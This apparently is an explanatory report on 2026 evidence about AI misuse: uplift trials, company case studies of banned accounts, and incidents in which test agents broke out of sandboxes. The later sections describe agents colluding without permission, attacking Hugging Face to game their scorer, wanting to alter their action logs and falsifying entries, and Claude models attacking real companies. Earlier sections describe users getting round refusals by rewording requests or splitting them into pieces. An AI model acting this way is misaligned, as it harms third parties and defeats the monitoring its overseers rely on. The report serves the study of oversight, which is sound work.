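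Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI group became less convinced that the models had helped them, while the other group became more convinced that AI would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, which suggests that novices needed to see someone do the work because text conveys practical know-how badly.

A later analysis, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and a co-author, 2026), found that bad advice was also part of the problem. It re-examined the participants' notebooks and conversations for one task, which began with a choice of materials and method that people could make entirely at a computer. The original study counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing the right materials. Only 12 finished the task, which made hands-on skill look like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had requested several options and then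 used the wrong ones. Only 29 tried an approach that could have worked, so as many as 41% of those with a workable plan succeeded, compared with 21% under the original count.

Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions. A repeat of the trial might therefore find more uplift. The increase might still be small, since some people who chose the wrong approach would probably have failed at the lab work anyway.

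### Novices at a computer

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect for tasks done entirely on a computer. They gave 57 novices questions and programming tasks from eight sets of biology tests, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Average accuracy was about 5% with the internet and just over 17% with AI. The odds ratio was 4.16 (plausible range 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI also outscored experts without it on three of the four test sets that had expert scores.

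UK AISI found a similar effect on written laboratory instructions. Non-experts' odds of writing feasible instructions were 4.7 times as high with AI as with the internet alone.

The computer and laboratory trials had different results mainly because an AI model can do nearly all of a computer task. In Zhang's trial, models working alone often outscored the people using them, so some participants would have scored higher by copying the model's answer. In a laboratory, the person still has to carry out the advice, and one mistake can ruin several days' work.

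The trials also differed in their ability to detect an effect, which widens the gap between their results. If AI raised the chance of success at each of three laboratory stages from 40% to 50%, the chance of completing all three would roughly double, from 6.4% to 12.5%. Hong and colleagues calculated that their trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect of that size, because so few people finished. The computer trial could detect an effect more easily because it collected many scored answers.

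One long virology task was an exception in Zhang's study, with the group without AI scoring 58% and the group with it scoring 53%. The researchers had given every participant the key scientific paper for this task, so much of the models' help on other tasks may have been in finding the right paper. The evidence for this is weak, because the researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to answer.

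### What trained people gain

Novices are the easiest people to recruit for trials, but they may not be the most dangerous users. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with some university training in biology could gain more than novices, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. Specialists are more likely to gain speed and breadth than new abilities. The same is probably true of states, which already employ specialists and own laboratories. With AI's help, more novices might attempt an attack, and the most capable attackers, experts and states, would become faster or more ambitious.

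Evidence on trained people comes mostly from written plans. In 2025 Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The table of studies in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists uplifts of 2.53 times for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times for Claude Sonnet 4. In groups this small, one unusually able person can shift the average considerably. Of seven developers, only Anthropic reported such a trial, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025).

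In April 2026 Anthropic reported two trials of Claude Mythos Preview with biologists who had doctorates but no weapons expertise. In the first, participants' written instructions contained 4.3 critical failures on average, down from 6.6 with the older Opus 4.6. This is a clear improvement, but a plan with four critical failures would still not work, and no participant produced a complete plan. In the second, graders found no plan that both drew heavily on the model's help and was likely to work.

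Anthropic nevertheless already treats several Claude models as able to help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use known biological or chemical weapons, according to MCNAIR's review of the company's September 2026 assessment of Mythos 5.1. Anthropic has not settled whether models can replace or greatly speed up expert researchers, and MCNAIR wants it to run more trials with people to find out. Such trials are hard to arrange. METR (2026), a post by one of the laboratory trial's authors, points out that expert teams are harder to recruit than novices, and that success is harder to define when the research is new. The novice trial alone cost $1.9 million, and four new frontier models came out while it was running.

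### Hacking with advice and hacking by agent

In cybersecurity, researchers have tested both people using a chatbot and an AI agent working almost alone on the same challenges. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the first trial, which the research organisation RAND ran for UK AISI from September 2025 to January 2026. Researchers divided 157 people into a group with AI and a group without, and had them try to break into practice systems. Each exercise required a chain of steps, as a real intrusion would.

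AI made little measurable difference to whether people completed a chain, and almost nobody finished the harder ones with or without it. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 among people with technical backgrounds. Novices gained most on the first questions, so AI may have got them started, or kept them motivated, more than it helped them throughout. Most of these differences were not statistically significant. Half of the people with AI encountered at least one refusal, and refusals slowed them down.

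RAND then gave the challenges to Claude Code, a programming agent from Anthropic, running on two models from early 2026. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that it solved each challenge in under an hour, at a total cost of less than $20. The people giving the instructions used no real knowledge of hacking and stepped in only when a program got stuck.

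The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using an agent, because the models were also newer than those in the first trial. Still, the user's lack of skill matters much less with an agent than with a chatbot. A novice using a chatbot has to enter each suggested command correctly, understand any error message and decide what to try next, while an agent does all of this itself.

An agent also extends one person's reach:

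expected successes = number of attempts × chance of success per attempt

With a chatbot, the number of attacks someone can attempt depends mainly on their time. Someone who spends eight hours on each attempt can make five in a 40-hour week. With agents, the number depends mainly on money. At $20 a run, $1,000 pays for 50 attempts, and the agents can work at the same time. If one attempt in ten succeeds, the average number of successes per week rises from 0.5 to 5, even though the person has learned nothing. Real criminals also have to find targets and turn access into money, which may keep the number well below five.

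Expertise still helps when a task is too hard for the agent to finish alone. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that in a three-day hacking contest with 1,078 teams, the best teams completed up to 4.1 times as many tasks with AI agents as without, while less skilled teams did worse with them. The contest was not a randomised trial, so some of the difference may reflect which teams chose to use AI. But both the contest and RAND's work fit a pattern in which novices can catch up with experts on tasks within an agent's ability, while experts pull further ahead on harder ones because they can spot the agent's mistakes and redirect it.

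### How fast cyber capability is growing

UK AISI tracks how long a cyber task models can complete by themselves, measured by the time a human expert would need. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, uses the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that was 16 minutes. If the length doubles every D months, then after t months it is

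L = L₀ × 2^(t/D)

where L₀ is the starting length. In November 2025 the institute put D at eight months, and in February 2026 it revised this to 4.7. Starting from 16 minutes, a year's growth leads to about 45 minutes at the slower rate and 94 at the faster one.

Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat both trends by a wide margin. Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at the six longest tasks, each estimated to take a human expert at least eight hours, so the tests could no longer measure its limit. The exact rate is uncertain because AISI timed human experts on only about a third of its tasks and estimated the rest. AISI also capped how much text a model could process per task, and models did better without the cap.

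A separate study supports this. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research tested models against ten security professionals and estimated that AI's offensive cyber capabilities have doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models on simulated attacks and found that performance kept rising as the institute used more computing power on each attempt. A well-funded state could therefore get more from the same model than a lone criminal.

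By May 2026, Mythos Preview had completed one of AISI's simulated network attacks in six of ten attempts and another, which no model had previously solved, in three of ten. Earlier that year, it was still reasonable to think that AI could help with the steps of an attack but not carry out a whole one. TechInformed had covered a report that described agents losing track of what they were doing and failing to recover from simple errors.

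Anthropic gave few people access to its strongest models mainly because their abilities could help attackers. The commentary *Claude Mythos* explains that Mythos Preview could have given anyone with a credit card ways to break into almost all software, including every major operating system and browser. When Anthropic launched the later Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, it cited the risk that their cybersecurity and biology skills would help malicious users. It also found that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers with chemical and biological weapons, but judged that the model fell short of its threshold for novel ones.

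A company has some commercial interest in describing its product as dangerously powerful, and developers have been too cautious before, as when OpenAI initially withheld GPT-2, an early language model that turned out to be harmless. But the fears about GPT-2 were vague, while AISI's tests independently support Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview's hacking ability. The biological claim has less outside support because it depends more on Anthropic's own judgement.

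### What sceptics can still argue

High test scores can be a poor guide to what people achieve with AI. Epoch AI, a research group, found that models had nearly maxed out most public multiple-choice tests of dangerous biology knowledge, so these tests are now of little use for comparing risk. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* notes that tests built from images chosen for scientific papers may leave out the failed experiments and ambiguous results of ordinary laboratory work. Hong's trial is the best evidence that high scores can mislead, and scientists' own experience supports this. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* reports that a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT found that researchers use AI a great deal but get less help from it with laboratory work.

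The objection that knowing how to carry out an attack doesn't mean being able to do it is much weaker in cybersecurity, where the work consists of typing commands into a computer. RAND's AI agents did the hacking themselves.

In biology, a lack of practical skill still hinders would-be attackers, though probably less than the laboratory trial first suggested. AI agents are also taking over more of the surrounding work. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) reports that every agent tested beat the median expert on three computer-based tasks, and that one model's instructions to a laboratory robot worked in practice. Robots could eventually reduce the need for manual skill, but a would-be attacker would need access to one.

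None of these trials tested whether an attacker could obtain the necessary materials. Hong's participants worked in a laboratory that was already equipped and stocked, and the computer trials needed no supplies. An attacker would have to obtain both the laboratory and the supplies without attracting attention. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought that if a future trial showed a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be only twice as likely, though a doubled risk of a pandemic would still be very serious.

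AI also helps defenders, but nearly all of the trials measure only attack. AISI's simulated networks, for example, had no one defending them. An agent that makes 50 clumsy attempts to break into a monitored network may expose itself each time. Sperisen and colleagues call for tests with active defenders who can notice an intruder and respond.

Attackers and defenders each have advantages. *Tipping the Scales* (2025) warns that defenders may be unable to afford the best AI for everything they have to protect, while attackers can concentrate on one part. But a software company can search its own code for flaws before releasing it, and a single repair protects every customer who installs it. AISI says defenders have already reported significant advances in using recent models to find flaws.

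Much therefore depends on who gets a new ability first and how quickly people install security patches. In July 2026 AISI estimated that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the leading closed models in cyber capability, compared with six to ten months for those released between January and September 2025. A bank with a full-time security team can probably install most patches within that time, but a small clinic may never get them if its supplier no longer updates its software.

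## Misuse that AI companies have detected

Trials measure what people could do with AI, but evidence of what they have done with it comes largely from AI companies, whose investigators can often read what a criminal or spy asked for. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish case studies of accounts they have banned. These are probably the most detailed public record of misuse, but each company chooses which cases to publish and sees only part of what happened in each.

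### How a company finds misuse

Detection often starts with software that flags suspicious requests. Investigators then read the flagged conversations and look for other accounts with the same owner. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes looking for patterns of behaviour instead of judging isolated exchanges. If the investigators conclude that someone broke the rules, the company bans the accounts, adjusts its filters and may alert governments or other AI companies. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse that it had found through automated safeguards and its own investigations.

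Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that in May 2026 a filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, spread more easily and evade the immune system better. Such work can help scientists develop vaccines, but investigators looked further because this project was to take place at a military research institute. They found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the platform's operator was back within days and later set the platform to send biology questions to more permissive models.

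Some cases begin with a tip from outside the company. All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group, alerted Anthropic to a propaganda operation in the Central African Republic. A tip from OpenAI led Anthropic to someone in Kenya who was producing political posts in batches of 50 and passing them off as the views of ordinary citizens.

Users also expose themselves through what they tell chatbots. Iranian propagandists hid their location from Anthropic, then named their institutions and job titles while talking to Claude. Huo (2026), in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, reports that Russian operatives used ChatGPT to update their bosses, which revealed more about campaigns that had not previously been linked to Russia. Heavier use of AI can therefore make some bad actors easier to monitor, because their internal work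 gives AI companies evidence that their published propaganda would not contain.

### What a company cannot see

An AI company usually can't track an operation once the material leaves its service. Anthropic can read a fake news story while Claude is writing it, but needs outside research to find out where the story appeared and whether anyone believed it.

An AI company may also be wrong about who is using its model. One hacker ran a month-long campaign using only access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, so his requests were mixed in with those of legitimate users. The chikungunya platform used a service for which the AI company keeps no record of what users write.

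Misuse can look like ordinary work even in a complete record of a user's requests. A procurement manager in Moscow used Claude to help buy goods for Russian government and defence customers in ways that got around European trade controls. He asked for price enquiries, lists of suppliers and tender documents, as honest buyers do. Anthropic says such cases are particularly hard to identify because each request is mundane.

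Many operations also use several companies' products. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that people may use different AI models at different stages of their work. A company that sees only the translation stage of a fraud may mistake it for ordinary translation.

A ban also does not undo what someone has already built. A consultant, probably based in Mali's capital, used Claude to develop a surveillance platform for the country's intelligence service, covering about 25 million SIM cards. At his request, Claude removed a warrant requirement from the part of the platform that writes a dossier on any phone number. Anthropic banned him, but the platform runs on local computers with its own AI models, without Claude.

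### Anthropic's September 2026 report

Anthropic's report covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It sorts the cases into seven areas of harm:

| Area | Example | Known result |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber operations | One person attacked European political parties, media and think tanks | Access to at least 14 of 42 targets |
| Influence operations | A French advertising agency ran about 70 fake news websites | At least 8,913 articles, most with little sign of real readers |
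| Surveillance | A consultant built the Malian phone-monitoring platform | The platform was deployed |
| Scams and fraud | A Chinese studio ran dating apps on which AI personas posed as people | At least 25,000 people talked to the personas in two weeks |
| Biological misuse | A researcher planned experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals | Plans at a very early stage |
| Conventional weapons | A group in northern Yemen wrote guidance software for rockets and missiles | One test launch, which apparently failed |
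| Distillation | Operators linked to Alibaba collected Claude's reasoning to train other models | More than 151 million exchanges in three months |

The biological cases differ from the rest because Anthropic does not claim that the scientists meant any harm. It included them because the same research could help someone make a weapon.

In the US Navy case, a user linked to Iran had Claude collect and analyse public information about American naval forces in the region, which resulted in a set of handbooks with recommendations for targeting those forces. The handbooks included a list of American personnel, taken from the captions of public military photographs, and research on known weaknesses in ships' computer equipment. The same account was also being used to design parts of a mass-surveillance system for use inside Iran.

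Anthropic banned the account and passed intelligence to government authorities. It doesn't explain what first drew its attention to the user, and it reports no attack that relied on the handbooks. Since the information was public, Claude mainly helped by finding and combining it. A state could have assigned analysts to this work, so Claude probably just made it faster and cheaper. The speed can still matter in a conflict, because a ship's position is useful only for a short time.

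The Yemeni group was working on a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with an intended range of more than 2,000 kilometres, and a family of missiles that included a hypersonic design. It used Claude Code in place of human software engineers to write software that steers and stabilises a vehicle in flight. The group ran several copies of Claude at once, assigning one to write the software and another to review it.

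Claude's safeguards blocked many, but not all, of the group's requests. The group hid what the software was for and divided the work among many sessions, none of which revealed the whole project. Anthropic found the group through an internal investigation into suspected weapons development. By then the group had test-fired a guided rocket and returned to Claude within hours to work out what had gone wrong.

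Anthropic has no evidence that the group produced a working weapon. It says the people in its weapons-software cases already had relevant expertise and hardware. Claude still did the work of specialists who may be hard to recruit in northern Yemen. The group also has a simulation toolkit that works without Claude, so it kept some of the benefit after the ban.

### From the 2025 espionage case to lone operators

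In November 2025 Anthropic described an espionage campaign that used its AI model Claude as a hacking agent. The company attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group and estimated that Claude had done 80–90% of the work, with people making a few important decisions. The group targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a small number of them. Claude also made mistakes, such as claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work.

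By September 2026, Anthropic was reporting that this way of working had spread to every class of attacker it investigated. A French-speaking activist working alone attacked European political parties, using AI agents to look for weaknesses, check one another's findings and help build his tools. He took about 140,000 records, some including people's political opinions, from one political campaign platform. He then published a dark web service where anyone could look up people linked to the movement he opposed.

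A Russian-speaking operator, whom Anthropic connects to state espionage, used AI at every stage of a campaign against more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The operator stole emails from at least eight organisations, software from a company that makes drone components, and more than 300,000 identity records from a North African government agency. Parts of this account have outside support, since Microsoft had described the same method of theft in July 2026 and Anthropic's attribution agrees with earlier public reporting.

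CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* says that state hackers have lost the skill advantage they once had over lone criminals. Anthropic's cases support the more limited conclusion that one person with agents can now run a campaign that used to need a team. They don't show how often such attempts succeed, because Anthropic selected its most notable cases, which would be unlikely to include a novice whose agents got nowhere.

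People also made the decisions that mattered most to them, such as whom to attack and how to make money from what they stole. None of the operations depended on a kind of attack that was new to defenders. Anthropic adds that greater AI autonomy did not always mean greater harm, since a human directed every step of several of the most serious break-ins. Autonomy mainly made attacks cheaper and faster, so victims who were once not worth the effort became worth attacking.

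### Influence operations and their audiences

Agents matter less in propaganda, where producing text is only a small part of the job. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, describes a Russian operation and an Iranian one that spread their messages through organisations or people that looked independent.

The Russians set up a fake research centre that claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that they recruited local researchers, who wrote much of the centre's material and seem not to have known whom they were working for. They used ChatGPT to produce fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation. Some of these claims reached enough people that fact-checkers investigated them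 and officials denied them.

The Iranian operation invented seven journalists and pitched their articles to real publications. OpenAI found nearly 100 articles under their names at about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost two million Facebook followers. The operation used ChatGPT to polish the articles, write the pitches to editors, and produce batches of social media comments, which attracted few likes or replies.

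Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media*, reports that OpenAI rated the two operations 4 and 5 on a six-point scale and had never before reported one it considered high-impact. But OpenAI also found that they closely resembled complex operations from before AI, although AI made some of the work easier. Much of their reach came from unwitting researchers and from editors who accepted the articles.

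Anthropic's cases have a similar pattern. The company rates influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from one, for material that stays within a single community on one platform, to six. Seven of the eight operations it rated scored between one and three. The other, in the Central African Republic, scored four. Its Russian-speaking operator had Claude turn pro-Russian talking points into scripts for a radio station that broadcast them every day. The station had been on the air long before the operator used Claude.

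Anthropic linked that operator to Politology, an organisation that grew out of the Wagner Group's influence work. OpenAI found signs that Politology was also behind the Latin American research centre. If both companies are right, Politology was using their models on two continents, and neither company could have seen the full extent of the work from its own records.

Even wide reach doesn't prove that a campaign changed anyone's mind. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) accepts that AI can increase both the quantity and the quality of foreign influence campaigns, but treats their effect on public opinion as an open question. Companies can count articles, views and followers, but measuring persuasion would require surveys of similar people who did and did not see the material.

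### Why the strongest models are almost absent

Only one case of misuse in Anthropic's report, a distillation case, involved the company's most capable models, the Fable and Mythos classes. The rest used its Opus line or its smaller and older models. This pattern has several possible explanations, with different implications.

Safeguards have probably limited some misuse. A bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude, but only with weaker models, because filters on the stronger ones block that kind of work. Anthropic estimates that the researcher got limited, mostly clerical help as a result. The Chinese company Zhipu tried to copy Fable's cybersecurity skills, gave up, and switched to an older Claude model and another American company's model because Zhipu thought their safeguards were weaker.

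Timing is another factor. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, then withdrew it for most of that month under a US government order. The public could therefore use it for only about nine of the 39 weeks the report covers, and several of the operations had started before its release. Mythos was never available to the public. Investigations also take time, so misuse of Fable in August might not have been detected by September.

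Some people may also have misused Fable without Anthropic noticing. The report can't rule this out because it contains only what the company detected.

The finding is therefore modest evidence that strong safeguards work, and weak evidence that the strongest models are safe from misuse. It also means the cases are little help in judging whether misuse grows as models approach the frontier. They do show that a model can be useful to a criminal without being the best available. Claude Opus 5, which is not in the Fable or Mythos class, took about an hour to draft a complete grant application for research on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. Filters allowed this because the stated aim was to weaken the virus.

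### What a count of detected cases can show

If a company reports twice as many cases as it did the year before, misuse has not necessarily doubled. The number of cases it detects is

detected cases = users × share who misuse the model × share of misusers caught

An invented company has ten million users in its first year. One user in 100,000 misuses its model, and it catches half of them. Any of three changes would double its count the following year:

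| | Users | Misusers per 100,000 users | Share caught | Detected cases |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| First year | 10 million | 1 | 50% | 50 |
| More users | 20 million | 1 | 50% | 100 |
| More misuse per user | 10 million | 2 | 50% | 100 |
| Better detection | 10 million | 1 | 100% | 100 |

The number of detected misuse cases could double because oversight improved, even if misuse is no more common. A falling number is just as ambiguous, since it could mean that misusers have learned to avoid detection.

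Companies could do much to separate these explanations. They could publish the number of users alongside the number of cases, to account for growth. They could run this year's detection software on last year's records, where they still have them, to see whether the software improved. They could also hire people to imitate criminals on secret test accounts and see how many their investigators catch.

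Ecologists have a method for estimating how many animals they have missed, and it could work here too. It needs two independent ways of finding cases, such as automated flags and outside tips:

estimated total = (cases found by flags × cases found by tips) / cases found by both

If flags find 60 cases, tips find 40 and 20 appear in both groups, the estimated total is 60 × 40 / 20, or 120. Together, flags and tips find 80 different cases, so the company has missed about a third of the estimated total. The real total is likely to be higher, because both methods tend to find clumsy criminals and miss careful ones.

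To show whether failing oversight caused the misuse, companies would also have to record which safeguard should have stopped each case and why it did not. Anthropic gives some of this information. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian user who was building spying tools, but refused less often when he broke the work into small, harmless-looking pieces. In another case, Claude refused a request from a user linked to Chinese security services, but when the user reworded it, Claude produced a document naming ten private citizens for the authorities to control.

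In these cases, weak safeguards let misuse through. This happened mostly because Claude lacked context or gave in when a user tried again, and not because the models had become too capable to monitor. With the fake dating apps, Claude sometimes recognised in its written reasoning that the conversation was harming someone who was seriously ill or distressed, but carried on in character. That reasoning could be read, but no safeguard acted on it in time.

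Companies also have a stake in the impression these reports give. A long list of banned accounts makes a company look vigilant, and Anthropic uses its biological cases to argue for giving advanced abilities only to vetted users, a policy it already favours. Outsiders can't check most of the evidence because it consists of private conversations.

Still, the reports include several things a company would prefer not to admit, such as users who returned within days of a ban and safeguards that failed. Outside investigators had also independently described some of the same operations. The cases are good evidence that these kinds of misuse happen, but much weaker evidence of how common misuse is or how much harm AI added, because no comparison group did the same work without AI.

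### Mass-casualty attacks

The sources published up to mid-October 2026 show no publicly confirmed mass-casualty attack that depended on AI. A 2026 opinion article in Breaking Defense and *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, from Harvard's Belfer Center, both treat a major AI-enabled terrorist attack as something that could still happen.

An attack "depended on" AI only if AI gave the attacker real uplift. To establish this, investigators would need the attacker's conversations with the AI and a good idea of what he could have done without it. If he ran an open-weight model on his own computer and then destroyed the computer, they might never find out.

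The absence of such an attack is somewhat reassuring, but rare events are hard to judge from a short record. If attacks happen independently at an average rate of r per year, the chance of seeing none in t years is

P = e^(−r × t)

Chatbots like ChatGPT have been widely available for about four years. If attacks occurred at an average rate of three every four years, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none in that time. Four years without an attack therefore make a higher rate unlikely, but they are compatible with one attack every five or ten years. They also provide little evidence about the newest models, which have been available for only a few months.

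In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, the Washington think tank CSIS predicts that AI's effect on terrorism will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". It says terrorists will probably rely on commercial and open-source tools and use them as opportunities arise, with propaganda and recruitment among the most important uses. CSIS also cautions that many claims about AI and terrorism start from speculative worst cases instead of demonstrated use. The prediction fits the company reports, in which AI mostly makes familiar activities cheaper and faster. It is less useful for judging the risk from biological weapons, because a single successful attack could kill more people than many years of ordinary terrorism.

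Stephen Casper, Max Kamachee and their co-authors at the Belfer Center examine how particular mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments might contribute to a first major attack. They make nine falsifiable predictions about how it may happen and describe two hypothetical scenarios. A falsifiable prediction is specific enough for events to prove it wrong, unlike a general warning that AI might help terrorists. For instance, a hypothetical prediction that the attackers will use an open-weight model would be wrong if they used a proprietary one.

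The Belfer Center predictions concern how the first attack will happen, so they mostly cannot be tested until one occurs. Even then, a single attack could match several predictions by luck. Until then, they are mainly useful because developers and governments can try to avoid the predicted mistakes. The predictions cover cyber, biological and chemical terrorism, but not attacks with guns or ordinary explosives, even if AI helped to plan them. The Breaking Defense article argues that AI companies should give such conventional threats about as much importance as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones, and hire terrorism experts to do so.

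## Incidents in which AI agents exceeded their instructions

In 2026, AI agents attacked real companies and people although nobody had asked them to. Most of the known cases began as tests of hacking ability, in which an agent had to break into a practice system and also attacked a real one. No criminal or spy took part, so these incidents are mainly evidence about whether people can monitor and control capable agents, and only indirectly about misuse.

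### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets that people share online. OpenAI had given the agents ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved. It intended each agent to work alone in a sandbox, a computing environment sealed off from other systems.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated without permission through an internal software store. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the intrusion. Most had tasks that were impossible to complete as set.

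The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer for their tasks worked. Within hours of finding one another, they could produce an answer to any of the tasks, but they wrote in their reasoning that the scorer would reject answers they had not reached in the intended way. In fact, the scorer never checked this.

Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026), in *Deviant Machines*, The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, give the main dates:

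| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves a note asking other agents for a missing file |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices that agents are reaching the internet, but the company does not respond adequately |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff let the evaluation continue |
| 4 July | The agents' activity causes an outage, and OpenAI later rebuilds the software store, which erases their messages |
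| 8 July | Agents in a new round of tests start communicating again |
| 11–13 July | The intrusion is at its height |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack without knowing whose AI was behind it |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether the attack affected its own data |
| 19 July | An internal tool flags unusual account activity at OpenAI |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents were responsible |
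| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* describes how OpenAI realised that it and Hugging Face were investigating the same incident. OpenAI's investigators had found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' material and asked Hugging Face to cancel them, and Hugging Face replied that it already had.

### Why OpenAI took so long to notice

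More than seven weeks passed between the first warning and the discovery. Stopping an agent in time takes an alarm, a person who treats it as serious and a response that comes soon enough:

chance of stopping it = a × e × r

Suppose a monitor raises an alarm in 90% of incidents, someone escalates only 30% of those alarms, and the response arrives in time in 90% of the escalated cases. The company then stops about 24% of incidents. A better monitor that raises an alarm in 99% of incidents would lift this to only 27%, whereas escalating 90% of alarms would lift it to 73%.

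OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* acknowledges that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Hugging Face had a similar problem. Lemieux and Abouzeid note that its security software correctly linked the first signs of the attack but did not rate them urgent enough to alert the on-call team.

Delay allows more harm when the intruder is a group of agents. Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. That is about five a minute. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI will now alert staff to problems within 30 minutes. Agents working at that pace could take about 150 more actions in that time. A fast alert helps only if staff act on it, and on 27 June they had an alert but let the test continue.

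During the tests, OpenAI used neither its usual product safeguards nor a monitor that read the agents' reasoning. According to Lemieux and Abouzeid, OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. It's easier to build a monitor for a known incident than for a new one, but the agents' openness makes the estimate believable. At least a fifth of the agents that Wijk and colleagues examined expressed a clear interest in altering the records of their own actions, often in plain words.

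The record of actions was less trustworthy than the reasoning. About 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated contained falsified entries, all of them small, so an overseer who read only the actions could have been misled.

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, had access to more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, and took no payment from the company. OpenAI could remove confidential information from what they published, though they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They looked mostly at the period 7–13 July, so the account of the missed warnings in May and June relies largely on what OpenAI said.

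### How a few agents became hundreds

*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) recreated the first step of the incident, in which agents that couldn't finish a task asked for help on a message board nobody had assigned to them. In a control version, one line of the configuration pointed the agents to a read-only copy of the software store instead. None of the 70 agents in this version posted on the message board, although it was still running, apparently because of that small change.

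Seventy agents are too few to rule out rare behaviour, however. If each of n agents has a chance q of starting something like the message board, the chance that at least one does so is

P = 1 − (1 − q)^n

If each agent has a one in 10,000 chance of exceeding its instructions, a trial of 70 agents would show no incidents more than 99% of the time. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and among 20,000 the chance that at least one would exceed its instructions is about 86%.

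After one agent set up the main board, more than 50 others found it by themselves within a few hours. Of the 533 agents active on it as the attack gathered pace, over 90% soon joined in. In their reasoning, they recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they were also inclined to help their "peers". Some agents refused to take part. By pooling their work, the agents achieved things that Wijk and colleagues think a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, even if it ran for a long time. A company that tests one agent at a time could miss the danger of agents acting together.

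OpenAI had also trained for some of the qualities involved. The internal research model that led the intrusion had been trained to be persistent and to work well with other agents. Forlini adds that OpenAI gave some agents far more room to reason than its customers get, and that they behaved worst when they had a lot of time and a task that might be impossible.

### Anthropic's four incidents

After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and disclosed three incidents on 30 July. It found a fourth in August. In all four, the instructions stated that Claude had no internet access, but a mistake in an outside partner's setup had left the connection open. None of the instructions listed which systems Claude was allowed to attack.

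In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public library that most programmers use to install Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, downloading user data in bulk and deleting records. An internal research model broke into other organisations' accounts but stopped when it recognised that they were real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked outsiders in January, about seven months before anyone at Anthropic noticed.

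The first search had missed that case, so Anthropic widened it to about 481 million transcripts. Software picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed them. The wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. This is reasonable evidence that no similar cases remain, but an AI reviewer may miss misbehaviour of a kind it was not looking for.

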